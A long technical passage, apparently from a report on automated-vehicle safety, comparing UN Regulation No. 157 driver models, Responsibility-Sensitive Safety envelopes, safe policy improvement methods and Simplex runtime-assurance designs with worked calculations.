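An authority can account for differences in design by running more than one model. Kristiansson started with 3,060 cut-ins, removed those in which the other car would have ended up behind, and ran both UN driver models on the rest. Model 1 avoided a collision in 82.3% of these and model 2 in 92.7%. Both models crashed in 207 cut-ins. Only one crashed in another 300, and it was model 1 in all but four. The models therefore had different outcomes in 59% of the cut-ins in which at least one of them crashed.

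He suggests using model 2 as the desired behaviour and model 1 as the performance of an average attentive driver, which might be good enough. An authority could then treat a collision as a clear violation if both models would have avoided it, as no violation if neither would have, and as a case to investigate if only one would have. In the near-crashes, one model responded later than people and the other earlier, so a careful driver may well fall between them.

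Counting a collision as a violation only if both models would have avoided it would protect the manufacturer more than the public. On Kristiansson's grid, this rule would excuse a vehicle in all 300 disputed cut-ins. Both models can also be wrong when they agree, because they may share a flaw. Neither UN driver can steer, so a person might have been able to steer around a collision that both class as unpreventable.

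### When the manufacturer chooses

Regulation No. 157 lets manufacturers take guidance from either model, so they can pick the more favourable one. Model 1 is more lenient in the standard cut-in, and model 2 is more lenient in a cut-out at 130 km/h. If a manufacturer could choose separately for each manoeuvre, it could use the more lenient model both times. The draft guidance to the 2026 global rules gives manufacturers even more choice, because it does not presume that any approach is better than another.

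Two manufacturers could both report using performance model 1 and still have applied different standards, because versions of the model can have different settings. Kristiansson's version builds up braking much faster than it would under the Regulation's figures, and it has an automatic emergency brake that applies 0.85 g instantly once the other car enters the driver's path. By hand calculation, with the 2-metre-wide cars in his simulation, this version needs an initial gap of about 10.2 metres in the standard cut-in instead of 12.1.

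The authority can prevent most of this by specifying the model, its settings and the software version before anyone runs the vehicle through the scenarios. If it leaves the choice to manufacturers, it can still require results under both UN models and an explanation of every scenario in which the two models give different verdicts.

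## Can a fixed safety margin replace the comparison?

An authority could avoid arguing about the reference driver's settings at every approval by using a *safety envelope*, a condition on distances, speeds and responses that an inspector can check on a single run. The minimum following distance of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h is a simple example. The envelope must be strict enough that any vehicle that keeps to it avoids every collision a careful driver would have avoided. Someone has to prove this once, using a reference driver, and after that the inspector needs only the vehicle's own run.

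### When the substitution is valid

An envelope can replace the comparison if two conditions hold:

1. In every preventable scenario, the vehicle can keep to the envelope.
2. In every preventable scenario, a vehicle that keeps to the envelope avoids the collision.

If the second condition holds, a vehicle that keeps to the envelope in every preventable scenario has no violations, which is scenario-wise dominance. The first condition makes it possible to satisfy the rule. If that condition fails, the authority has to excuse some breaches, and the second condition guarantees nothing in the excused scenarios.

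Even a valid envelope can show only that a vehicle meets the requirement, not that it fails. A vehicle that breaches the envelope may still avoid the collision with a smaller margin, so a breach is not yet a violation, but it is a reason to run the comparison.

Ciuffo and colleagues (2020) liked envelopes because they are transparent, rest on physical laws and can be tightened as technology improves. But they objected that an envelope limits how manufacturers design their vehicles, and that fixed values could hinder innovation. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* makes the same distinction between rules that set a result, such as avoiding a collision, and rules that prescribe how to drive. It describes the second kind as riskier because an arbitrary limit can force manufacturers into a worse design.

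### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye and its parent company Intel introduced in 2017. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written for Intel, lists the five RSS rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

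The first rule becomes a formula for the following distance, which RSS bases on what would happen if the car in front suddenly braked. Time to collision would be a poor basis. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car travelling at 10 m/s behind one travelling at 9.99 m/s. An emergency braking system that acts at a time to collision of 2 seconds would do nothing until the cars were 2 centimetres apart.

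Let *v* be the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the car in front. In the worst case that RSS allows for:

- the car in front brakes at *c* until it stops, which takes w²/(2c) metres;
- the car behind accelerates at *a* during its response time ρ, covering vρ + aρ²/2 metres and reaching a speed of v + aρ;
- the car behind then brakes at *b* until it stops, which takes another (v + aρ)²/(2b) metres.

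The car behind must not travel farther than the car in front plus the gap, so

safe distance = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

If the result is negative, any gap is enough. Comparing the stopping points is enough only if the car behind brakes no harder than the car in front (b ≤ c). In that case the gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink it keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped, so it is smallest at the start or the end.

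*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* uses a response time of 0.75 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s² for both cars. With these values, the safe distance is 20.0 metres when both cars travel at 60 km/h, and 32.9 metres at the speeds of the standard cut-in, 60 and 40 km/h.

RSS has a similar formula for the sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short. So two cars in neighboring lanes can drive side by side, or with one close behind the other. When a situation becomes dangerous because of a car ahead, the *proper response* of the car behind is to brake at *b* or harder after the response time, and to keep doing so until it has stopped or the distance is safe again.

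### What the proof establishes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sketch a proof by induction that a car starting at a safe distance and always responding properly never hits the car in front. While the distance is safe, there is no collision. At the moment it stops being safe, the gap is exactly the safe distance, which by definition leaves enough room for the proper response even if the car in front brakes as hard as RSS allows for. The response ends with the car at a standstill or at a safe distance again, and the same argument then applies from there.

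The same argument works for any pair of braking patterns, as long as the distance formula matches them. This is useful because real braking takes time to build up. At the jerk in the Regulation's driver models, building up to 6 m/s² adds 3.9 metres to the stopping distance from 60 km/h.

The proof assumes that the sensors report the car in front correctly, that the brakes deliver at least *b*, and that the car in front never brakes harder than *c*. It also assumes a safe distance at the start, which a cut-in can remove. If the slower car in the standard cut-in changes lanes 12 metres ahead, where RSS requires 32.9, it has broken the second rule and is responsible for the danger. The proof then guarantees only that the car behind would not be to blame for a collision.

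Unlike RSS, United Nations Regulation No. 157 requires the vehicle to avoid a preventable collision regardless of who created the danger. If every car followed RSS, the cut-in at 12 metres would not happen. But some people do cut in at that distance, so a further argument is needed to show that the RSS proper response avoids every collision that the reference driver would have avoided.

The braking proof from an earlier section provides one for some cases. With the values above, the standard cut-in becomes dangerous as soon as the sideways movement begins, and a driver who follows RSS starts to brake 0.75 seconds later. If the brakes are as strong as those in performance model 1, this driver is never faster than model 1's driver, at least until both have slowed to 40 km/h, and needs an initial gap of 7.8 metres instead of 12.1. With the 1-second response time that Ciuffo and colleagues used,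 the driver would need 9.1 metres, which is still less than model 1 needs but more than the 8.0 metres of performance model 2.

### Machine-checked proofs

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction from the viewpoint of logic, describes RSS as a way to break safety down into concrete, checkable conditions, with the aim of proving that these conditions guarantee safety. Several groups have since done parts of this work with software that checks each step of a proof.

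In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) modeled the rules for following another car in KeYmaera X, the proof program that Kolčák et al. and Prebet et al. also used. They proved that no collisions occur in the model and that its distances are optimal. They turned the model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof, and derived monitors that measure how closely a simulated car agrees with the model. A crash found when testing an unproved version can be traced back to the model.

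Cars can approach a junction from several directions, and nobody has a single formula for the safe distance. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses an algorithm to work out a sufficient condition for a given strategy, such as stopping before the crossing, to be safe. The paper claims that its formal framework is the first for proving such strategies safe at intersections.

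*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) treats each RSS rule as a pair, a condition and a proper response, with a proof that the response is safe whenever the condition holds at its start. Engineers can build a pair like this into a vehicle with three components:

- a main controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify;
- a backup controller, which carries out the proper response;
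- a switch, which hands control to the backup when the condition fails and returns it once the condition holds again with some margin.

The proof then holds for the whole vehicle without any need to verify the main controller. The switch has to act slightly early, though, because the gap can shrink between two checks of the condition. In the standard cut-in, with a check every 0.1 seconds, it can shrink by 0.56 metres.

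These proofs establish that a vehicle avoids collisions under the stated assumptions, without using a reference driver. In every scenario where the assumptions hold, the vehicle therefore does at least as well as the reference driver. In other scenarios, the proofs leave the comparison unresolved.

### The cut-in rule in Regulation No. 157

Besides the driver models in its annex, the Regulation has a fixed rule for cut-ins in paragraph 5.2.5.2 of its main text. It doesn't prescribe a distance to keep. Instead, one formula picks out the cut-ins in which the vehicle must avoid a collision, and an inspector can apply it to a single run. The vehicle must avoid the collision if

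time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The other car must also keep its forward speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

Multiplying both sides of the formula by the closing speed V shows that the gap must be larger than V²/12 + 0.35V, the distance needed to brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the delay covers perception and the time the brakes take to build up.

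In the standard cut-in, V is 5.56 m/s, so the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. To compare this with the other boundaries, we need the gap when the sideways movement began. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.9 metres, the other car starts from the centre of its lane, its tyres are flush with its sides, and the marking has no width. The tyre is then 0.8 metres from the marking and has to move 1.1 metres to reach the measuring point, which takes 1.1 seconds. In that time the gap shrinks by 6.1 metres if the vehicle keeps its speed. The rule therefore requires the vehicle to avoid the collision from an initial gap of 10.6 metres. If the tyre had 10 centimetres farther to travel, the initial gap would be 11.2 metres.

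Performance model 1 requires the vehicle to avoid a collision only from 12.1 metres, so the fixed rule is stricter here. The earlier example vehicle, which needs 12.4 metres, breaks the fixed rule at every gap between 10.6 and 12.4 metres. Its violations under model 1 disappeared when the reference driver's delay was increased by 0.1 seconds, but it still breaks the fixed rule, because the delay is written into that rule and can't be disputed.

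The order changes when the other car moves over at a different speed:

| Sideways speed | Fixed rule requires avoidance from | Model 1 requires avoidance from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 16.7 m | 14.1 m |
| 0.74 m/s | 12.8 m | 12.8 m |
| 1 m/s | 10.6 m | 12.1 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 8.6 m | 11.4 m |
| 2 m/s | No requirement | 11.0 m |

In a slow cut-in, model 1's driver reacts when the other car leaves its wandering zone, long before that car reaches the measuring point. A vehicle that waited for the measuring point would satisfy the rule, but at a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s and an initial gap of 15 metres, it would have a collision that model 1's driver would avoid. Above about 1.5 m/s, the sideways movement is visible for less than 0.72 seconds, so the rule doesn't apply. At the speeds of the standard cut-in, meeting the fixed rule therefore guarantees dominance over model 1 only for sideways speeds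 between about 0.74 and 1.5 m/s. It doesn't guarantee dominance over model 2, whose driver needs only about 8.0 metres in the standard cut-in.

Measuring at one late moment can also weaken the requirement for a faster vehicle, as happens in a comparison that starts too late. Suppose the initial gap is 11 metres. At 60 km/h, the time to collision at the measuring point is 0.88 seconds and the vehicle must avoid the collision. At 65 km/h, it is 0.48 seconds, below the limit of 0.93 seconds for that speed, so the rule no longer requires anything.

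The original 2021 text of United Nations Regulation No. 157 combined the fixed rule with the comparison. In conditions that the fixed rules did not specify, the system had to minimise risks at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. This is reasonable because an inspector can apply the formula quickly and reserve the simulation for the slow drifts and sudden swerves that the formula leaves out. But it works only if the comparison also applies to cases the formula covers when the reference driver sets the stricter standard.

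### The price of caution

An envelope that allows for sudden braking has to be large. Without the acceleration during the response time, the RSS formula is the same as performance model 2's formula for the unsafe distance, U₁. At 60 and 40 km/h, U₁ is 26.8 metres. An authority could require vehicles to keep at least that distance.

In the standard cut-in, the other car reaches the lane marking after 0.8 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by 4.4 metres. If the initial gap is below 31.3 metres, the cut-in leaves the vehicle closer than the required 26.8 metres. Model 1's driver avoids a collision if the initial gap is at least 12.1 metres. For every initial gap between 12.1 and 31.3 metres, the scenario is therefore preventable but the vehicle can't keep the required distance, so the first condition for the substitution fails.

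The vehicle could try to satisfy the rule by staying 27 metres behind every slower car in the next lane, in case one of them moves over. Other drivers would fill the space, and the vehicle would have to drop back again. RSS avoids this by requiring the vehicle to respond when it loses that distance. The vehicle can then always keep to the envelope, but the guarantee against collisions no longer follows from the distance alone.

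The size of the envelope also depends on what the car in front might do. Weast notes that a vehicle required never to hit the car ahead would always have to assume that car could brake like a racing car. With the earlier values, the RSS distance between two cars at 130 km/h is 42 metres. It rises to 118 metres if the car in front can brake at 20 m/s² instead of 6. Weast therefore argues for "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions that each society can adjust to its own driving habits. This is a sensible way to keep traffic moving, but choosing how hard a car might reasonably brake requires the kind of judgement that the envelope was meant to avoid, and is no more objective than choosing how quickly a careful driver reacts.

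The RSS distances are too cautious for some purposes. *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a method for generating critical test scenarios, describes them as intentionally conservative. This is desirable on the road but makes it harder to find difficult situations that a vehicle could still survive, so the method replaces them with a version based on physical limits.

Ciuffo and colleagues proposed keeping the envelope's formulas but using them to simulate a driver who follows RSS. The results would determine which scenarios are preventable, and manufacturers' vehicles could drive in any way that avoided the same collisions. They expected this approach to replace the human driver model completely once the first automated vehicles were on the market. But a simulated driver who follows RSS is itself a reference driver, so the authority would still have to compare two runs. The standard would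 instead be based on what technology can do, and Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't show whether automated vehicles are statistically safer than people.

### Collisions that an envelope allows

The second condition can fail as well. Suppose an automated vehicle follows another car at 60 km/h at exactly the RSS distance of 20.0 metres, and the car in front brakes at 1 g, harder than the 6 m/s² the formula allows for. That car stops in 14.2 metres. The automated vehicle responds after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² as required. It needs 35.6 metres to stop but has only 34.2, so it hits the other car at 15 km/h even though it never left the envelope.

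Model 1's driver follows 2 seconds behind and avoids this collision. The Regulation's minimum distance of 26.7 metres would also have been enough if the vehicle had started braking within about 1.06 seconds. The fifth RSS rule, to avoid a crash whenever possible, might have required the vehicle to brake harder than 6 m/s². But the proof of the first rule doesn't depend on the fifth rule, and the inspector can't check the fifth rule with the distance formula.

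Following the envelope can even cause a collision, as it did in a few of the cut-ins that Ciuffo and colleagues simulated. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h, and a car 20 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 10 km/h, drifts towards its path at 0.7 m/s. Each car is 4.3 metres long, and they start 1.6 metres apart sideways. A driver who doesn't brake is 3 metres past the slower car when it enters the driver's path after 2.3 seconds. A driver who follows RSS starts to brake after 0.75 seconds and is still alongside when the slower car moves over, so it hits the side of the driver's vehicle.

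In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, RSS was the only one of four driver models to crash in cut-ins of this kind. Passing so close to a drifting car is not careful driving, and a small error in either speed would turn the near miss into a crash. Under scenario-wise dominance, the vehicle that braked still violates the requirement.

### Checking the envelope while driving

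A vehicle can check an envelope during every journey, an advantage that a comparison lacks. *EvoEye* (2026) places time to collision and RSS among the *rule-based monitors*, which are fast, easy to interpret and easy to install. Other monitors, including EvoEye, learn the signs of trouble from data. EvoEye monitors signals inside the driving software as well as the distances to other cars.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) presents a controller that also corrects the problems it detects. Its example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. The method calculates a curve of permitted speeds for each distance and issues its own commands to keep the car from crossing it. It applies the same principle as RSS, though it is a different method.

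A monitor's correction can prevent a collision only if the vehicle carries it out. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which proposes its own monitor, compares it with RSS and other monitors in two simulated encounters. In the first, animals crossed the road and RSS requested braking, but the software that chose between possible plans gave the original plan a higher score and followed it. The vehicle braked later and still collided. This shows why the switch in the three-part design has to be able to overrule the main controller. In the second encounter, with a pedestrian in the lane, RSS prevented the collision, while a monitor based on the driving software's uncertainty did not. Both encounters were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often any of these monitors fails.

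Delays also increase the RSS distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to vehicles that send part of their driving computation to remote computers. With the earlier values, a connection that added 0.1 seconds to the response time would increase the RSS distance at 60 km/h by 2.9 metres.

RSS also relies on the vehicle's own picture of its surroundings, so if the sensors miss a pedestrian, it has no distance to check. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that monitors like RSS check distances and speeds and are not designed to catch errors of meaning. The paper covers driving software that combines camera images with a language model, which may misread its intended direction or report objects that do not exist. A vehicle that turns onto the wrong road at a safe distance from everyone breaks no distance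 rule.

### Thirty-three metrics that disagree

Authorities can choose from many envelopes. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, a study for the American road safety regulator, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) compared 33 safety metrics published between 1967 and 2022, including RSS, the Fuzzy Safety Model and the fixed rules of Regulation No. 157. They applied the metrics to one car following another on a straight road, using the highD recordings of German motorways and test-track recordings with many near-crashes and 117 collisions.

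For metrics that label each moment as safe or unsafe, the researchers calculated the share of moments on which two metrics agreed. For metrics that produce a number, they checked whether two metrics ranked pairs of moments in the same order. On the resulting index, 1 means complete agreement and 0 complete disagreement. The average over all comparisons was 0.65. For the safe-or-unsafe metrics, the average was 0.92 on the test track and 0.73 on the motorway.

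Part of the disagreement has a trivial cause. Regulation No. 157 scored very low on the motorway because Singh and colleagues treated every moment above 60 km/h with a car ahead as unsafe, following the original speed limit for automated lane keeping. The choice of settings explains more of it. They tested three versions of RSS, two of them with values that other researchers had fitted to recordings of human driving. For two cars travelling at 60 km/h, the formula gives these distances:

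| Version of RSS | Response time | Braking, car behind | Braking, car in front | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit to human driving | 1.924 s | 4.585 m/s² | 4.585 m/s² | 71.6 m |
| Second fit to human driving | 0.117 s | 7.986 m/s² | 8.086 m/s² | 3.4 m |
| Values close to the Regulation's | 0.75 s | 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 25.5 m |

If cars are 4.3 metres long, a lane could carry about 2,000 an hour with gaps of 25.5 metres and about 800 with gaps of 71.6 metres. With a gap of 3.4 metres, most passengers would be alarmed, and no human driver could stop in time if the car ahead braked hard. The same proof applies to all three versions because it holds for any values one enters.

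Two metrics can disagree without either being unsound, because one valid envelope can be more cautious than another. But the choice of metric does affect how vehicles rank. On the test track, the car with the highest collision rate ranked as the least safe under all three versions of RSS, while a different car ranked as the least safe under the Fuzzy Safety Model and the rules of Regulation No. 157.

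## What do reinforcement learning and control theory guarantee relative to a baseline?

Much like the regulator, engineers who want to replace a controller they trust need assurance that the new one does no worse. Researchers in reinforcement learning and control theory have developed guarantees of this kind, mostly without driving in mind. Those from reinforcement learning usually apply to average performance, while those from control theory restrict the states that the machine may enter.

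A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. For a car, the state might be its speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and the actions might be different levels of braking. Each action yields a numerical reward. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. The *baseline policy* is the existing policy, which has often produced the available data. Let ρ(π) be the expected return of policy π.

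*Safe policy improvement* means finding a new policy for which

P(ρ(new) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is a tolerance and δ is the accepted risk of error. If ζ is 1 point and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the new policy's expected return is no more than 1 point below the baseline's. This probability reflects how little a limited set of data reveals about the world. It is not the probability that a particular run ends safely.

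### Testing a candidate on recorded runs

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, test a new policy on old recordings before anyone uses it:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's expected return.
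4. Adopt the candidate if the bound reaches the required level, such as the baseline's return. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

The test set must be separate because trying several policies on the same data increases the risk of error. With two policies and a 5% risk for each, the total risk can reach 10%.

The candidate didn't drive in any of the recorded runs, so the method uses importance sampling. It multiplies each run's return by a weight, which is the product over all steps of

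candidate's probability of the recorded action ÷ baseline's probability of that action

Let Y be the weighted return of a run, capped at c, with the original returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For n test runs in which Y has standard deviation s, the lower bound is

mean of Y − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Suppose the mean is 0.80, s is 0.5, c is 5 and δ is 5%. The bound is 0.71 with 1,000 runs and 0.78 with 10,000. If the baseline's return is 0.75, the candidate passes only with the larger test set.

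The bound assumes that the future resembles the recordings. Thomas and colleagues also offer two tighter bounds, one from a t-test and one from repeated resampling of the data. They call these "semi-safe" because they add assumptions that may be false.

Long runs are a serious problem for this method. A car that makes a decision every 0.1 seconds makes 100 in a ten-second run. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the baseline to take each recorded action, the run's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800; if it is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A handful of runs can therefore dominate the estimate. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) notes that a tight bound of this type can require 10 million runs.

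The baseline must also vary its actions. The drivers in Regulation No. 157 always respond the same way to a given state, so recordings of them would contain no evidence about what happens when a car brakes differently.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the method to an automated vehicle that keeps learning. The vehicle adopts a candidate policy when the lower bound on its return, obtained by resampling, exceeds the current policy's estimated return, and the process then repeats. According to the paper, performance should rise with each round. However, the current policy's return is only an estimate, and the risk of error accumulates over the rounds. Thomas and colleagues originally put the risk of ever adopting a substandard policy at no more than 2δ, regardless of the number of rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ for k rounds in *Errata for “High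 Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the limit after ten rounds is 50%, although the true risk may be lower.

### Comparing policies under every plausible model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, first use the data to build a model of how each action changes the state. They assume a known limit on the model's error for each state and action, and treat every model within those limits as plausible. They then look for the policy π that maximises

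the minimum, over all plausible models M, of ρ(π, M) − ρ(baseline, M)

The baseline scores zero, so the best policy can't score below zero. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline, with no tolerance for a shortfall.

Both policies face the same model, for the same reason that both drivers in a coupled simulation face the same weather. Suppose the data leave open whether the road is slippery, and the expected returns are:

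| | Good grip | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| **New policy** | 90 | 70 |
| **Baseline** | 85 | 65 |

A more common test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. It would reject the new policy because 70 is less than 85, although the new policy is 5 points better on either road.

Petrik and colleagues also limit how far the new policy can fall short of the best possible one. The shortfall is never larger than the baseline's own, nor larger than

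2γR/(1 − γ)² × (model error along the best policy's path + model error along the baseline's path)

where R is the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.95 the factor in front is 760R, but two returns can't differ by more than 40R. The second limit is therefore useful only if the two errors add up to less than about 5%.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that assumes the model is exact for the baseline's own actions. This is reasonable if the baseline has produced plenty of data. But if the baseline takes each available action some of the time, the approximation assumes that the whole model is exact.

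### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) raises that objection and proposes a simpler method, SPIBB, which counts how often each action occurs in each state. If an action occurs fewer than N times in a state, the new policy must take it there exactly as often as the baseline does. The method can optimise how often the policy takes the other actions.

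Suppose that in one state the baseline holds its speed 50% of the time, brakes gently 40% of the time and brakes hard 10% of the time. The data contain 200, 150 and 3 examples of these actions, and N is 10. The new policy must still brake hard 10% of the time, and gives the other 90% to whichever of the two remaining actions has the higher estimated return.

Laroche and colleagues prove the safe-improvement guarantee with a tolerance of

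ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2SA × 2ˢ/δ)) − estimated improvement

Here V is the largest possible return, S is the number of states (also the exponent of 2), and A is the number of actions. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that the world's rules don't change.

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 5% and N = 10, the first term is 181V. No two returns can differ by more than 2V, so the guarantee rules nothing out. To reduce the first term to 0.1V, the threshold N would have to be about 33 million examples. Researchers use far lower thresholds, such as the 10 in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). At those values, the evidence for SPIBB comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may take rarely seen actions less often than the baseline does, and it was even safer in their experiments, although it has no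 such guarantee.

To get more from the same data, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calculates the threshold for a chosen tolerance by binary search and uses structure that different parts of a problem share. For a car, tyre grip affects braking at every speed, so data from one speed could help predict braking at another.

*SNPL* (2025) handles several objectives at once. It considers only policies whose lower bounds show the required change on every objective, picks the one with the best estimated result, and returns the baseline if none qualifies. It adds random noise to the selection so that the same data can be used both to choose a policy and to test it. An authority could set separate objectives for pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants, but each objective would still be an average.

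### A better average with new failures

Safe policy improvement compares expected returns from the start of a run. Suppose the return is 1 for a cut-in without a collision and 0 for one with a collision. In 10,000 cut-ins, the results are:

| Vehicle cutting in | Cut-ins | Baseline's collisions | New policy's collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a dry road | 9,000 | 90 | 18 |
| Car on a wet road | 900 | 45 | 18 |
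| Car towing a low trailer | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **135** | **56** |

The new policy's average return is 0.9944, compared with 0.9865 for the baseline. If these figures are exact, the new policy satisfies the guarantee with zero tolerance. But it hits 20 trailers, while the baseline hits none. The guarantee is a form of aggregate superiority (allowing a tie or a small loss), so it doesn't imply scenario-wise dominance.

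An optimiser with a separate entry for every state could brake differently for cars with low trailers, so it would not need to do worse on them to do better on other cars. A neural network may treat them like any other car. SPIBB would keep the baseline's braking for trailers if it counted them separately and found too few examples, but if it counted them with the other cars, there would appear to be enough data to change it.

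Even a separate entry for every state doesn't solve the problem completely, because a state's expected return averages over what other people do next. Suppose a policy moves further left than the baseline when passing parked cars. In every million passes, it hits one opening door instead of five, but it also hits two overtaking motorcyclists whom the baseline would have missed. The policy is better on average in that state even though it creates new victims.

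### Limiting the loss during learning

A system that learns while in service has to try unfamiliar actions to find out how good they are. The simplest version of this problem is a *bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a default option with average reward μ₀ and require that, after every round t,

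total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats these steps:

1. Calculate a range of plausible average rewards for each option.
2. Propose the option with the highest upper limit.
3. Use the lower limits to estimate the total reward if it takes that option.
4. Take the option if the total would still satisfy the requirement, and otherwise take the default.

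Suppose μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 10%. Each round with the default adds 0.05 to the learner's reserve, and each round with a worthless option subtracts 0.45, so nine default rounds offset one such trial.

Wu and colleagues assume that the options' average rewards stay fixed and that the random noise is limited. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the requirement holds in every round. Meeting it adds a loss of order KL/(αμ₀) to that of unrestricted learning, where K is the number of alternatives and L grows slowly with the number of rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

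The requirement limits only the running total. If every trip without a collision earns 1 and the baseline never collides, α = 10% permits an average of ten collisions in 100 trips. A much smaller α permits fewer collisions but doesn't protect any particular trip.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to rewards that depend on the circumstances of each round. Driving is harder because each action also changes the next state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline may then not rebuild the reserve immediately. If the learner has put the car in a bad position, the baseline has to start from there.

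### Handing over to a trusted controller

Control engineers have the same problem with fallbacks. In the *Simplex architecture*, the design described in the previous section, a supervisory switch hands control from an unverified main controller to a backup. A vehicle with a careful driver as its backup may still be less safe than that driver.

At 60 km/h, the driver from performance model 1 needs a gap of 28.2 metres to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes at 1 g, and normally keeps a longer one. Suppose this driver is the backup, but the main controller has been following at 15 metres. The supervisor hands control to the backup as soon as the car ahead brakes. The backup responds as it normally would, but still hits the other car at about 51 km/h. The collision is a violation if the comparison lets the reference driver choose its own following distance, because that driver would never have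 been so close.

The supervisor therefore has to act before the main controller takes the system out of the region where the backup can keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all safety constraints. The *recoverable* states are a set of admissible states that the system never leaves once the backup takes over in any of them.

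If a run starts in a recoverable state, and the supervisor lets the main controller act only when the next state will also be recoverable, the system never reaches an inadmissible state. When the main controller's next action would lead to an unrecoverable state, the backup takes over from a state it can still handle.

In the example, the main controller must stay at least 28.2 metres behind, plus another 1.7 metres if the supervisor checks only every 0.1 seconds.

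The state also includes anything that the backup stores in memory. In the standard cut-in with an initial gap of 15 metres, the driver from performance model 1 has nearly 3 metres to spare. Suppose this driver is the backup, and the supervisor hands over to it 1 second after the sideways movement begins. If the backup has been monitoring the other car from the start, its reaction time is already running, and it brakes 1.525 seconds after the movement begins, as usual. If it starts monitoring only at handover, it brakes at 2.15 seconds. It would then need an initial gap of 15.5 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the other car. In the designs that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, the backup continuously calculates its response, even while another controller is in charge.

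### When recoverable states give dominance

A vehicle that stays in recoverable states throughout a scenario can't commit a violation in it. But the supervisor doesn't know what the other road users will do, so engineers have to define recoverable states for the worst behaviour they allow for. As a result, some preventable scenarios start outside the recoverable set. In the standard cut-in with an initial gap of 15 metres, performance model 1 avoids the collision if the other car keeps its speed, but not if that car brakes at 1 g during the lane change.

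The supervisor can still match the reference driver in such a scenario by using that driver as the backup and handing over at the start, so that the vehicle's run is identical to the reference driver's. This gives up any advantage the main controller has, such as being able to steer around the other car. It also doesn't account for how the vehicle got into the situation, which is the same starting-point problem that arises in simulation.

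Working out which states are recoverable is difficult. The backup may take over too late if the supervisor's estimate of the set is too large, and it intervenes unnecessarily if the estimate is too small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this difficulty as the main constraint on switching rules. Some rules predict only one control step ahead, which makes them fast, but they become overcautious when the estimate is restrictive.

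Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe a system that checks proposed sequences of commands while it is running and keeps a verified one in reserve, so the backup does not have to be proved safe in advance. In a case study, simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This method protects the vehicle as long as a safe sequence is available, whether or not the reference driver would have chosen that sequence.

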